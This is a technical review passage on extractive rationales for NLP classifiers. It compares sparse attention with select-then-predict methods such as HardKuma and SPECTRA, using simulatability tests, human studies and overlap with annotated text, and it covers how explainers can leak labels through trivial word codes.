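Treviso and Martins also varied k on IMDB and SNLI. CSR rose with the first few words and fell again when k became too large. They explain that an empty rationale contains no information about the classifier, and neither does one that consists of the whole text, because it would be the same whatever the classifier did. Given the whole text, the layperson has to classify it on its own, and will disagree with the classifier wherever a bag-of-words model would predict a different label. Between these extremes, the choice of words gives some information about the classifier's decision.

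The layperson's accuracy supports this account. On IMDB, a bag-of-words program trained on full reviews found the true label 88.96% of the time. Accuracy was 89.57% with only the ten words that the sparsemax classifier weighted most. On Yelp, it rose from 68.78% to 70.99%. The layperson did better with less text because a more accurate classifier had chosen the words.

One printed example shows how a longer rationale can undo this. The review praises a comedy called *Nothing*, and the sparsemax classifier labeled it positive. The top five words were "funniest", "worth", "great", "catchy" and "wrong", and the layperson guessed correctly. The full support added seven more words, including "ruining", "not" and "pointless", and the layperson switched to negative. In the review, "pointless" and "ruining" describe other films. The classifier could pick this up from the context, but the layperson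 received only isolated words. It also received no attention weights, so a word with barely enough weight to enter the support counted as much as the top one.

The opposite can happen too. An SNLI premise describes a woman pushing a bike with a baby carriage in front, and the hypothesis describes her pushing groceries in a cart. The sparsemax classifier wrongly predicted that the premise implies the hypothesis. Given the top four words, "baby", "carriage", "woman" and "front", the layperson guessed a contradiction. Given the full support, which also contained "pushing" and "is", the layperson reproduced the classifier's mistake.

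Extra words can help the layperson predict the true label while making it worse at predicting the classifier's decision. With 1.5-entmax on IMDB, going from ten words to the full support raised accuracy from 89.60% to 89.96% but lowered CSR from 93.32% to 92.55%.

A further experiment on English-to-German translation suggests that very few words may be enough. The layperson received the translation so far and k words of the English sentence, and had to predict the next German word that the translation model would produce. With sparsemax attention, CSR was 22.14% with no English words, 62.21% with one and 61.92% with five. The sparsemax support averaged 4.5 words, but most of them apparently did not improve the layperson's predictions.

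### Human readers

For IMDB and SNLI, Treviso and Martins repeated the test with people. They drew 200 texts at random for each task and gave them to two annotators per task, who saw the selected words in shuffled order as a word cloud and did not know which method had produced them. For IMDB they lowered k from 10 to 5. The table also gives the program's CSR on the same 200 texts:

| Rationale | IMDB words | IMDB people | IMDB program | SNLI words | SNLI people | SNLI program |
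|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sparsemax | 5 | 89.00 | 89.50 | 4 | 68.25 | 88.00 |
| Dynamic sparsemax | 12.8 | 87.75 | 92.50 | 8.0 | 72.25 | 82.00 |
| Top-k 1.5-entmax | 5 | 89.25 | 92.50 | 4 | 70.00 | 81.50 |
| Dynamic 1.5-entmax | 27.2 | 86.50 | 92.50 | 12.9 | 75.25 | 77.00 |

People did slightly better with top-k on IMDB and somewhat better with dynamic selection on SNLI. The sparsemax gap is 5 judgements out of 400 on IMDB and 16 on SNLI. A score near 70% has a standard error of two to three points here, so even the SNLI gaps could be partly or entirely due to chance.

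If the SNLI gain is real, it may have little to do with good selection. Dynamic selection showed two to three times as many words as top-k. Premises average only 14 words, so the 1.5-entmax rationales, at 12.9 words, contained nearly the whole premise. With that and the full hypothesis, annotators could solve the task without any help from the classifier. They seem to have done so, since with dynamic sparsemax rationales their answers matched the true label 85.00% of the time but the classifier's prediction only 72.25% of the time.

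The annotators could also tick a box when they were unsure. On IMDB, they ticked it for 9% of the top-k 1.5-entmax rationales and 13% of the dynamic ones. Agreement between the two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.81 for the top-k rationales and 0.60 for the dynamic ones. A cloud of 27 words from a long review is apparently harder to interpret than one of five. On SNLI, the extra words made annotators less unsure, and they ticked the box for 21% of the dynamic rationales, compared with 29% of the top-k ones.

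The program is a poor substitute for human readers when comparing the two selection methods. Under sparsemax, the program did better with dynamic selection on IMDB and top-k on SNLI, while people tended to do better with top-k on IMDB and dynamic selection on SNLI. The large automatic comparison therefore can't show which method serves human readers better, and the human comparison is too small to settle the question.

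### Training the explainer to be understood

In the experiments so far, nobody trained the explainer to help the layperson. Treviso and Martins also tried training the two together. The classifier, a softmax version, stayed fixed. The explainer was a separate recurrent network with its own attention, and training minimized

−log p(classifier's prediction | rationale) + λ × (squared distance between h̃ and h)

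with λ = 1. The first term is small when the layperson gives a high probability to the classifier's prediction. In the second, h is the average of the vectors that the classifier's encoder produces for the text, and h̃ is the explainer's estimate of it. This term pushes the explainer to process the text as the classifier does. It is only an encouragement, because the chosen words played no special part in the decision that they are supposed to explain.

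Such training could lead to a private code. An explainer given the prediction might always choose one word for "positive" and another for "negative". The layperson would learn the code, and CSR would approach 100% without the rationales explaining anything. To guard against this, Treviso and Martins barred the explainer from choosing any of 127 common English words, such as "the", and withheld the classifier's prediction from it most of the time. By the end of training, the explainer received the prediction with a probability β of 20%.

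They chose β by looking at the variety of the selected words, measured by Shannon entropy. Low entropy means that the explainer uses the same few words again and again, as it would in a simple code. The results on held-out data were:

| β | IMDB entropy | IMDB CSR | SNLI entropy | SNLI CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.16 | 93.04 | 9.81 | 80.74 |
| 0.2 | 6.05 | 98.52 | 9.81 | 93.44 |
| 0.5 | 5.63 | 99.68 | 9.45 | 95.81 |
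| 1 | 3.72 | 99.92 | 9.01 | 97.49 |

If these entropies are in bits, 3.72 is equivalent to about 13 equally common words across all the IMDB reviews, and 6.05 to about 66. The top softmax words had an entropy of 9.38, equivalent to about 670 words. Even the chosen setting therefore used a small vocabulary for IMDB. Treviso and Martins attribute this to the many repeated opinion words in long reviews.

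Human readers recovered the classifier's prediction 96.75% of the time on IMDB, from an average of 2.7 words. This was by far the best result in the study. On SNLI they recovered it only 58.00% of the time, the worst result, although the layperson program scored 93.50% on the same rationales. The annotators marked 65% of the SNLI cases as unsure.

The 35-point gap between the trained partner and outsiders is consistent with a private code. Short rationales alone don't explain it. When annotators saw words that other people had highlighted in the premises, also 2.8 on average, they found the correct label 83.25% of the time, compared with 70.00% with the jointly trained explainer. The entropy check did not detect the problem. Entropy on SNLI was as high as for the other methods, and the low value came on IMDB, where people understood the rationales best.

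Treviso and Martins used sparsemax to train the explainer because they needed exact gradients, but at test time they kept only the top-weighted words, at most five for IMDB and four for SNLI. The averages of 2.7 and 2.8 words are below these limits, presumably because sparsemax often left fewer words with non-zero weight. The most successful rationales in the study thus varied in length only up to a small cap, so the IMDB result is not evidence for unrestricted dynamic selection.

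### When the choice of words is a code

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, object to CSR as a measure because an explainer could select a period for positive texts and a comma for negative ones, and the layperson would then recover every prediction. They think the precautions in the joint training only partly solve the problem. A ban on 127 English words still leaves punctuation available. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, later acknowledged that training explainers directly for this kind of success sometimes led them to give away the label by choosing only punctuation or stopwords.

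Pruthi and colleagues also describe a code based on position, in which the explainer highlights the first words of a text for one category and the next few for the other. They expect this code to earn a perfect score too. That seems too strong for a layperson who receives an unordered bag of words, which doesn't preserve position. A code based on which words appear would still work.

Select-then-predict models face the same risk, because the selector and predictor learn together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, when the labels have no noise, the selector can encode the category by choosing at most one feature per input, as long as there are no more categories than features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (2024) describes a handwritten digit recognition system that selected a single pixel per image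 and kept its accuracy, because the pixel's location encoded the digit.

What the explainer leaves out can also carry information. *Hide&Seek* (2026) points out that an input with blanked-out features reveals exactly which features the selector chose. A selector could then drop a feature whenever it has a certain value, so that its absence communicates that value. Dynamic selection adds another possible signal, the number of words, which a bag-of-words layperson can use by giving every word a small extra weight towards one category. The attention was not trained to send such signals in the main comparison. Still, if the classifier happened to keep more words for some categories than for others, the layperson could benefit, and CSR would not distinguish this benefit from the effect of the words' meaning.

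The jointly trained explainer's IMDB rationales contained words such as "great" and "excellent", which anyone can interpret. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) discusses a selector that first decides on a category and then picks a word such as "nice" because it obviously supports that category. Readers would guess the prediction correctly but get a false idea of how the model reached it. An explainer that sometimes sees the prediction can learn to choose words the same way. The 96.75% shows that the explainer's words convey the prediction to people, but not whether the classifier relied on them.

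An explanation can give away the label and still be good, since a good reason for calling a review negative will usually sound negative. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that a program could recover the answer from human-written explanations alone about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. The paper proposes a measure that compares how well a program predicts the model's output from the input with and without the explanation. It makes this comparison separately for explanations that give away the answer and those that don't, then averages the two results. Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging solves the problem when the explanations are trivial codes.

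Their own solution is to withhold the rationales during the test. A program called the student learns to imitate the classifier from texts, predictions and rationales, then predicts the classifier's output on new texts alone, so a code for the label no longer helps. In their main experiment, the classifier was BERT, a pretrained transformer, and each rationale contained the top 10% of the words in a film review. With 2,000 training reviews and no rationales, a BERT student agreed with the classifier on 92.6% of new reviews. Rationales based on attention raised this to 95.2%, the best result among seven methods, while the position code lowered it to 88.3%.

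This result, from a test that is much harder to cheat, supports Treviso and Martins' finding that attention is a better source of rationales than gradients. Agreement changed little with the length of the attention rationales. It was 94.7% when they contained 5% of the text, 95.2% at 10%, 95.3% at 20% and 94.6% at 40%. But the method fixed the percentage for every text, so it did not test dynamic selection.

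People did not show the same benefit. Pruthi and colleagues divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups, showed them 40 reviews with rationales and asked them to predict the classifier's output on 20 new reviews without rationales. The group shown attention rationales was right 69% of the time, and the group shown random words was right 75% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

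### Simpler training and the claim of faithfulness

Treviso and Martins claim that sparse attention, besides matching top-k, is simpler to train than models that sample words. Their comparison with two select-then-predict models that sample words, Bernoulli and HardKuma, supports the claim about training. For the single-text tasks, the sparse attention classifiers had 474,000 trainable parameters, while the sampling models had 1.1 million. A pass through the Yelp training data took three hours with sparse attention and five with the sampling models, though the times were about equal on IMDB and AgNews. Sparse attention also needed no added penalties to keep the selection small and compact.

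Sparse attention did not reduce accuracy either. On IMDB, the sparsemax classifier had 91.52% accuracy, compared with 91.06% for HardKuma and 86.99% for Bernoulli. HardKuma was more accurate on SNLI, but Treviso and Martins used a stronger architecture for it there. HardKuma's rationales had a higher CSR on IMDB (94.72%) and Yelp (87.39%). This does not make them better, because the layperson was recovering a different classifier's predictions.

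Treviso and Martins describe rationales from sparse attention as more faithful "by construction", since the mechanism that selects the words also influences the decision. Their experiments do not test this, because they treat successful communication as a criterion of plausibility, and a layperson can recover a prediction from words that the classifier did not need. The claim depends entirely on the architecture, and it is weaker because the encoder mixes information across words.

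### From recurrent networks to transformers

The classifiers in this study are an older kind, with fixed word vectors and a small recurrent encoder trained from scratch for each task. Later work mostly starts from transformers pretrained on large amounts of text. These have many attention components in many layers, so they have no single support that could serve as the rationale.

Fernandes and colleagues adapted the joint training to transformers. They adjusted the explainer according to how well a student learned to imitate the classifier and, like Pruthi and colleagues, withheld the explanations at test time. With 500 training reviews from IMDB, the student agreed with the classifier 91.48% of the time, against 81.72% for a student trained without explanations. In this system, sparsemax instead selects which of the transformer's 48 attention heads to use, while softmax spreads the final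 weights over all the words, so turning these weights into a rationale again requires a cut-off. Treviso's doctoral thesis, *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation* (2023), includes the original study and also explains models that rate machine translations.

Other researchers have changed how the selection is trained. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) use a single transformer to classify the text and score each word for each category. To train the scores, they blend low-scoring words with an uninformative vector and check whether the model still predicts the category. The classifier itself learns only from full texts, so it cannot learn a code from the rationales. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses sparse attention to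 trace how information moves through a transformer.

The recent study most similar to the communication test is *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Hong and Roth used a large language model, GPT-5-mini, as the reader. They gave it a passage, a question and another model's answer, and asked it to predict how that model would answer a second question about the same passage. They measured how much an explanation of the first answer improved the prediction, using 1,204 pairs of questions and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

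Naming the most influential word changed the share of exact matches by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points. Naming three sentences instead of one increased the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, whereas naming up to three words still had almost no effect. One word can be enough to decide a sentiment label, but single words may be too small a unit for this task, because the reader already has the passage and needs to predict an answer to a different question.

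Neither Hong and Roth nor Fernandes and colleagues compare a fixed number of words with a support of varying size, so their results don't show whether the near-parity Treviso and Martins found for sparsemax would hold for a transformer.

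## Free selection against a preset word budget

In Treviso and Martins' experiments, the classifier's attention determined how many words to show. Guerreiro and Martins wanted direct control over that number, so their system, SPECTRA, caps it. They compared SPECTRA with sparsemax and with older selectors that pick words at random during training, and trained every model five times from different random starting points. The repeated runs help separate variation due to the texts from variation due to randomness in training.

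### Models that select before they predict

All the systems in this comparison are select-then-predict models. One network, the generator, reads the whole text and gives each word a mask value, where 0 removes the word. A second network, the predictor, receives the word vectors multiplied by their mask values and classifies the text. In Treviso and Martins' classifiers, the attention came after the encoder, so the vector at "catchy" could carry information about "songs". Here the mask is applied before the predictor reads the text, so a removed word cannot directly influence the predictor. The generator has still seen the full text, however, so it can encode the label in the mask.

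Lei and colleagues train both networks to minimize

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches)

A switch is a point where the text changes from selected to unselected words or back. Three adjacent words in the middle of a text cause two switches, while three scattered words cause six, so the last term favors phrases.

Each mask value in this model is 0 or 1, drawn at random with a probability that the generator computes for the word. This is a Bernoulli mask. Training should reduce the expected cost, which is an average over all possible masks, but a text of 20 words already has more than a million of them. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few masks and use the identity

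gradient of the expected cost = average of [cost(mask) × gradient of log p(mask)]

The resulting estimates are noisy, as a one-word text illustrates. Suppose the generator selects the word with probability 0.5, and the cost is 0.2 with the word and 0.8 without it. The true gradient is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training should raise the probability. A draw that includes the word gives an estimate of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and a draw that omits it gives −0.8/0.5 = −1.6. The average is correct, but half of the draws lower the probability. Subtracting a running average of the cost reduces the noise. If that average is 0.5, both draws give −0.6. Guerreiro and Martins also tested a version with this correction. Much of the noise remains in longer texts because a single cost covers the choices for all the words.

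Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace the Bernoulli mask with one they call HardKuma. The generator outputs two positive numbers, a and b, for each word, and the mask value follows in four steps:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the range slightly at both ends, for example with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
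4. Replace negative values of t with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

With a = b = 0.5, the draws 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give mask values of 0, 0.58 and 1. About 16% of all draws give exactly 0, and 21% give exactly 1. The draw u does not depend on the network, so training can compute how a small change in a or b would alter the mask value. The gradients still come from random samples, but Guerreiro and Martins suspect that these gradients vary less than the ones for Bernoulli masks.

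HardKuma also gives the designer some control over length. The probability of a zero and the expected share of selected words both have exact formulas. Bastings and colleagues add λ × (expected share − target share) to the training loss. During training, they raise λ while the expected share is above the target and lower it while the share is below. The same λ applies to all texts, so the share of words selected from a single text can still be above or below the target.

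On beer reviews, the model kept the percentages of text that the researchers specified. When it kept 13% of the text to justify the rating for a beer's look, 98.1% of the words it kept came from sentences that people had marked as being about the look. At the same percentage, the figure was 94.8% for a Bernoulli selector and 80.6% for the words with the highest attention weights.

### Collapse to everything or nothing

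As Bastings and colleagues point out, the prediction error does not stop a generator from selecting the whole text, which turns the model into an ordinary classifier. A penalty on the word count discourages this, but if the penalty is too strong, an empty rationale minimizes the loss. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found that both Bernoulli and HardKuma selectors tended to end up at one of these extremes. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute such collapses to gradient estimates so weak that a strong penalty overwhelms them. When Bastings and colleagues tried adjusting λ automatically for Bernoulli masks, training became unstable and the model still sometimes selected every word.

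Jain and colleagues dealt with collapsed selectors by cutting every rationale to a fixed length at test time. Their results for the Bernoulli selector therefore come from fixed-size selection, although the method lets the length vary. Performance still varied widely between runs. On SST, a dataset of short film-review snippets, the top-k version scored from .47 to .84 in macro F1. This metric is an average over the categories and equals 1 for perfect predictions.

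Guerreiro and Martins saw the same collapses with Bernoulli masks and used the same fixed-length cut. They tuned HardKuma more carefully and kept its own test-time rule, which picks the most likely outcome for each word instead of sampling. HardKuma then performed much better, but some runs still produced empty rationales.

### How SPECTRA limits the count

SPECTRA selects words without any random draws:

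1. The generator gives each word a score, which can be negative.
2. The score of a possible selection is the sum of its words' scores, plus a bonus for every pair of selected words that are next to each other.
3. A selection may contain at most B percent of the words in the text.
4. A layer called LP-SparseMAP converts the scores into mask values that respect this ceiling.

The last step comes from Niculae and Martins (2020), in *LP-SparseMAP*. Simply picking the highest-scoring selection would be another yes-or-no choice that gives training no useful gradient. The layer instead allows mask values between 0 and 1 and maximizes

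(score of the mask) − ½ × (m(1)² + … + m(n)²)

where m(i) is the mask value of word i. The squared term makes the values change continuously with the scores, as in sparsemax, and many of them are still exactly zero. Without the bonus for neighbors, each mask value is the word's score minus a threshold τ, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The threshold is zero unless the mask values would otherwise add up to more than the budget. Sparsemax also subtracts a threshold, but its values must always add up to 1, so keeping more words leaves less for each. SPECTRA can give every selected word a value of 1.

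The scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 add up to 3.5, which exceeds a budget of three words, so τ is 0.1 and the mask is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0. Four words have non-zero values because the budget limits the sum of the mask rather than the number of words. At test time, Guerreiro and Martins divide the scores by 0.001, which pushes nearly all mask values to 0 or 1. The mask in this example becomes 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

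The count can still vary below the ceiling. If the scores were 1.0, 0.9, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.5, SPECTRA would keep two words. If all the scores were negative, it would return an empty rationale, which sparsemax cannot do. This would suit a harmless comment with nothing to highlight. But any word with a positive score stays as long as there is room, and nothing in the selection step discourages use of the whole budget. A SPECTRA model that always used the whole budget would amount to top-k by percentage with a preference for phrases. Guerreiro and Martins report average rationale lengths for HardKuma and for sparse attention but not for SPECTRA, so it is unclear how much its count varies in practice.

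The bonus lets a word with a slightly negative score into the rationale if the word is between two selected words, because selecting it earns the bonus twice, once with each neighbour. Guerreiro and Martins set the bonus to 0.001 or 0.005. How strongly this favours phrases depends on the size of the word scores, which the model learns during training.

Selecting words within a budget takes more computation than sparsemax because the layer searches for the best combinations of words. It goes through the text word by word and tracks how much of the budget it has used. One pass through the IMDB training reviews took 600 seconds with SPECTRA and 120 with sparsemax. On the short SST snippets, SPECTRA took 20 seconds and sparsemax took 15.

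### Fusedmax

Guerreiro and Martins also tested a form of sparse attention that favors phrases but has no ceiling. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, define fusedmax as the weights p in the simplex that minimize

½ × (squared distance between p and the scores) + λ × (|p(2) − p(1)| + … + |p(n) − p(n−1)|)

The second term penalizes differences between the weights of neighboring words, so adjacent words tend to receive equal weights. Niculae and Blondel prove that the result is the same as smoothing the scores along the text and then applying sparsemax.

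Suppose three consecutive words score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.8. Sparsemax gives them weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.4, dropping the middle word. Smoothing with λ = 0.2 changes the scores to 0.8, 0.65 and 0.65, and the weights to 0.43, 0.28 and 0.28. With λ = 0.3, all three smoothed scores are 0.7 and each word gets a third of the weight.

Fusedmax may make a phrase readable by keeping its middle word, but if the scores across a text differ little from one another, it merges all of them and keeps every word.

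### Length and accuracy over five runs

The predictions were about equally good with and without a preset word limit. The table gives the average macro F1 over the five runs, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets. Hotels is a set of hotel reviews that the model classifies by their opinion of the location.

| Method | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no selection | .83 | .93 | .90 | .87 |
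| Sparsemax | .82 (.81–.83) | .93 (.93–.93) | .89 (.89–.90) | .89 (.87–.92) |
| Fusedmax | .81 (.81–.82) | .92 (.91–.92) | .88 (.87–.89) | .85 (.77–.90) |
| SPECTRA | .80 (.79–.81) | .92 (.92–.93) | .90 (.89–.90) | .91 (.90–.92) |
| Bernoulli, cut to top-k | .76 (.71–.80) | .92 (.92–.92) | .84 (.72–.88) | .66 (.62–.69) |

Sparsemax was one or two points ahead of SPECTRA on SST and AgNews, and one or two points behind on IMDB and Hotels. HardKuma was close to both on SST (.80) and Hotels (.90).

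The methods differed more in how much text they kept. The next table gives the average percentage kept, again with the lowest and highest runs. In the Beer dataset, the model predicts the rating of a beer's appearance from a review.

| Method | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Beer | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 17 (13–23) | 13 (11–15) | 2 (2–3) | 11 (9–13) | 3 (2–4) |
| Fusedmax | 60 (14–100) | 32 (10–66) | 2 (1–2) | 26 (3–98) | 4 (1–8) |
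| HardKuma | 15 (12–19) | 19 (18–19) | 3 (2–3) | 8 (0–17) | 9 (7–12) |
| SPECTRA's ceiling | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

These ranges describe differences between training runs, not between texts. On SST, where a snippet has about 19 words, one sparsemax run kept an average of about 2.5 words and another about 4.4, while F1 varied only from .81 to .83. Retraining the classifier could therefore produce much longer justifications for the same texts. This is a weakness of free selection, because the length was supposed to reflect how much evidence a text contains.

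This weakness is severe with fusedmax, where one run on SST kept every word and another kept 14%, with almost no difference in predictive performance. HardKuma has a target share, but its runs on Beer still ranged from empty rationales to 17% of the text. SPECTRA's ceiling is firmer because no run can exceed it, but it does not limit how far below it the average might fall.

Sparsemax also kept fewer words of each IMDB review than it did for Treviso and Martins, about six (2% of a 280-word review) compared with an average of 13. One likely reason is that Guerreiro and Martins divided the scores by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 during training, which multiplies the gaps between scores by 5 to 20 and tends to leave fewer words with nonzero weight. They chose this setting by hand, and it indirectly controls length, so the percentages in the table depend only partly on the texts.

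A percentage ceiling can be too low for short texts. In single runs with different budgets, SPECTRA's F1 on IMDB was .891 at both 2% and 20% of the text. On SST, it was .803 at 20% but .578 at 2%, which is less than half a word of an average snippet.

### Whether the budget improves the rationales

Two of the datasets, Beer and Hotels, come with human marks. Guerreiro and Martins measured the overlap between these marks and each method's rationales as an F1 score:

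| Method | Beer | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | .48 (.41–.55) | .17 (.07–.31) |
| Fusedmax | .39 (.29–.53) | .25 (.09–.31) |
| SPECTRA | .61 (.56–.68) | .37 (.34–.40) |
| HardKuma | .37 (.00–.90) | .52 (.37–.57) |

SPECTRA's worst run beat the best sparsemax run on both datasets, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Guerreiro and Martins attribute the weaker overlap of sparse attention to its uncontrolled length. They also note that the annotators marked whole sentences, which is another reason to expect low scores from it. A sparsemax rationale containing only the three most telling words in a marked sentence loses points for every other word in that sentence, including "the" and "of". SPECTRA usually skips such words too, so it also loses some points this way.

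The Hotels result depends heavily on length. People marked about 10% of the text, and sparsemax kept 3%. The overlap score is twice the number of shared words divided by the number selected plus the number marked. In a 100-word text with ten marked words, a three-word rationale could score at most 2 × 3/(3 + 10) = .46. A 15-word rationale that contained all ten marked words would score 2 × 10/(15 + 10) = .80.

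The formula also gives a rough estimate of the fraction of each method's selected words that lay in marked sentences. Sparsemax's score of .17 corresponds to about 1.1 of 3 words, or 37%. If SPECTRA used its full budget, its score of .37 corresponds to about 4.6 of 15 words, or 31%. By this estimate, a sparsemax word was at least as likely as a SPECTRA word to lie in a marked sentence, and SPECTRA scored higher because it selected more words. The estimate uses averages over texts and runs, and it would be more favorable to SPECTRA if its rationales were well under budget. HardKuma does better than both, with about 4.9 of 9 words, or 55%.

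Length cannot explain the Beer result in the same way, because sparsemax kept 11% of the text on average, slightly more than SPECTRA's ceiling of 10%, and still overlapped less with the marks. Something in SPECTRA's design did help there. It could be the ceiling, which prevents very long rationales for some reviews at the expense of others, the bonus for adjacent words, which suits marks that cover whole sentences, or the mask values, which don't have to add up to 1. Testing SPECTRA without the bonus, and again without the ceiling, would separate these effects, but Guerreiro and Martins report neither test.

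SPECTRA's preset lengths also relied on some information about the marks. Guerreiro and Martins took the Beer budget from earlier work on the same dataset, and they chose 15% for Hotels knowing that the marks average about 10%. Sparsemax used no such information. Dividing its scores by a larger number might have brought its Hotels rationales closer to 10% of the text and raised the overlap.

Even in a fair comparison, higher agreement with the marked sentences would show only that a method's selections are more plausible. Both methods keep unselected words from the predictor, and this measure does not show which method better reflects what the predictor used.

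### Varying the count at a fixed average

Jain and colleagues ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of letting the number of selected words vary. Their system, FRESH, trains its two models separately. The first, based on BERT, scores the words. A simple rule then cuts each text down to a rationale, and the second model learns to classify from the rationales alone.

The cutting rule had two versions. One kept the same percentage of every text. The other ranked all the words in the dataset together and kept that percentage of the total, so texts with many high-scoring words could have longer rationales than others. Every text kept a minimum number of words. Both versions kept the same total amount of text, so neither had the advantage that longer rationales usually have.

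Letting the number of words in the rationale vary did not help the classifier. For rationales made of separate words, the paper gives nine usable comparisons across five datasets and two ways of scoring words. The variable count had a higher F1 in five and a lower F1 in four, but no difference exceeded .014 or was statistically significant. When the rationale had to be a single unbroken span, the variable count did worse in all ten comparisons, with the largest loss (.043) on AgNews. Jain and colleagues conclude that the two versions do not differ significantly, but five of these ten losses have p-values below .05.

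The comparison may be unfair to variable counts for one of the two scoring methods, which uses BERT's attention weights. These weights add up to about 1 in every text, so a typical word in a 700-word review has a much smaller weight than one in a 100-word review. Ranking words across the whole dataset therefore tends to take words away from long texts, whether or not they contain less evidence. Sparsemax avoids this problem because it compares scores only within a text. The gradient-based method does not have this bias, and it showed no benefit from a variable count either. The experiment measures only how well a new classifier predicts the label, so the rationales could still differ in how useful they are to a reader.

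### Length in the selectors of 2025 and 2026

Recent select-then-predict models have mostly kept a preset length. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, penalize the distance between the selected share of the text and a preset level, and describe this as the most widely used constraint. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, use the same penalty and say that most earlier research does too. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, square the difference between the number of selected words and the target, which is 10% of the text for most of their IMDB models.

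Other selectors limit length less strictly. Jain and colleagues changed the Bernoulli model's penalty so that it applies only above a desired length. *Single-Pass, Depth-Selective Reading for Multi-Aspect Sentiment Analysis* (2026) penalizes the average mask value without a target, much as Lei and colleagues penalized the word count.

These choices treat short rationales differently. Suppose the target is 15% and each text is a comment of 100 words. Going by the Wikipedia annotations, a reasonable rationale might have 3 words for a harmless comment and 35 for a personal attack. Before multiplication by a constant, the penalties are:

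| Penalty | 3 words | 15 words | 35 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words (Lei and colleagues) | 3 | 15 | 35 |
| Share above the target (Jain and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Distance from the target share (Liu and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Squared distance in words (Dai and Goebel) | 144 | 0 | 400 |

The penalty sizes can't be compared between rows because each method uses its own constant. Only the last two penalties push the generator to add words to the harmless comment. The number of selected words can still vary, because a large enough gain in prediction outweighs the penalty. However, training pulls every text towards the same share of selected words.

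Researchers often set the share of text to select by matching the share that human annotators marked. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020), whose method selects whole sentences, suggests a setting of 0.1 if annotators marked 10% of the text. Where no annotations exist, it suggests tuning the setting to balance accuracy against length. Matching the annotators' share gives a selector an advantage in any later test of overlap with their marks.

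Another argument for a preset level does not depend on human marks. Liu and colleagues observe that prediction error is a poor guide to how much evidence a text contains. If a review includes both "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much", either sentence is enough to predict a positive label, and adding the other barely reduces the error. Training a selector only to predict well therefore does little to make it select the rest of the evidence. This may be why sparsemax kept so little of the hotel reviews. A preset share forces the selector to include more, though the additional words may be irrelevant.

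Yuan and colleagues show how irrelevant the selected rationales can be. When they used the basic select-then-predict design to predict beer smell ratings, replacing a small recurrent network with BERT lowered the rationales' overlap with human-marked words from 41.8 to 32.0. In 48% of the test reviews, the BERT version predicted correctly from a rationale that contained at most a fifth of the marked words and was at least 30% punctuation and function words. They attribute the problem to BERT's final layers, where the vectors of different words become so similar that the generator can hardly distinguish them.

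Brinner and Zarrieß use the classifier to guide the rationale's length. Their training requires that the selected words suffice for the prediction and that the remaining words do not. It penalizes the selection as long as the classifier, given only the remaining words, assigns the category more than a small preset probability. In the restaurant example, selecting only one sentence would leave the other as evidence, so this penalty favors selecting both. A separate penalty favors short rationales, but the amount of text that must be selected to remove the evidence can still differ between inputs.

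## Whether the attended positions are the words that mattered

Select-then-predict models remove words before the predictor receives the text, but the sparse attention classifiers that Treviso and Martins trained drop positions only after an encoder has combined information from different words. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) argue that attending to only a few positions therefore doesn't mean that only a few words influenced the decision. Their paper is the main case against using the attended positions as an explanation.

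### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument began with ordinary softmax attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither condition held consistently in BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text forwards and backwards.

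For the first condition, Jain and Wallace measured each word's importance in two ways, with gradients and with leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. They compared these rankings with the attention weights using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and near 0 when they are unrelated. Average agreement with gradients was about .4 on the film-review datasets SST and IMDB, but only about .1 on 20News, where the task is to tell hockey posts from baseball posts.

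For the second condition, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these substitute weights, because Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each text. They instead trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending to other positions, which also worked. On IMDB, one such model had very different attention from the original but a similar F1, .905 against .902.

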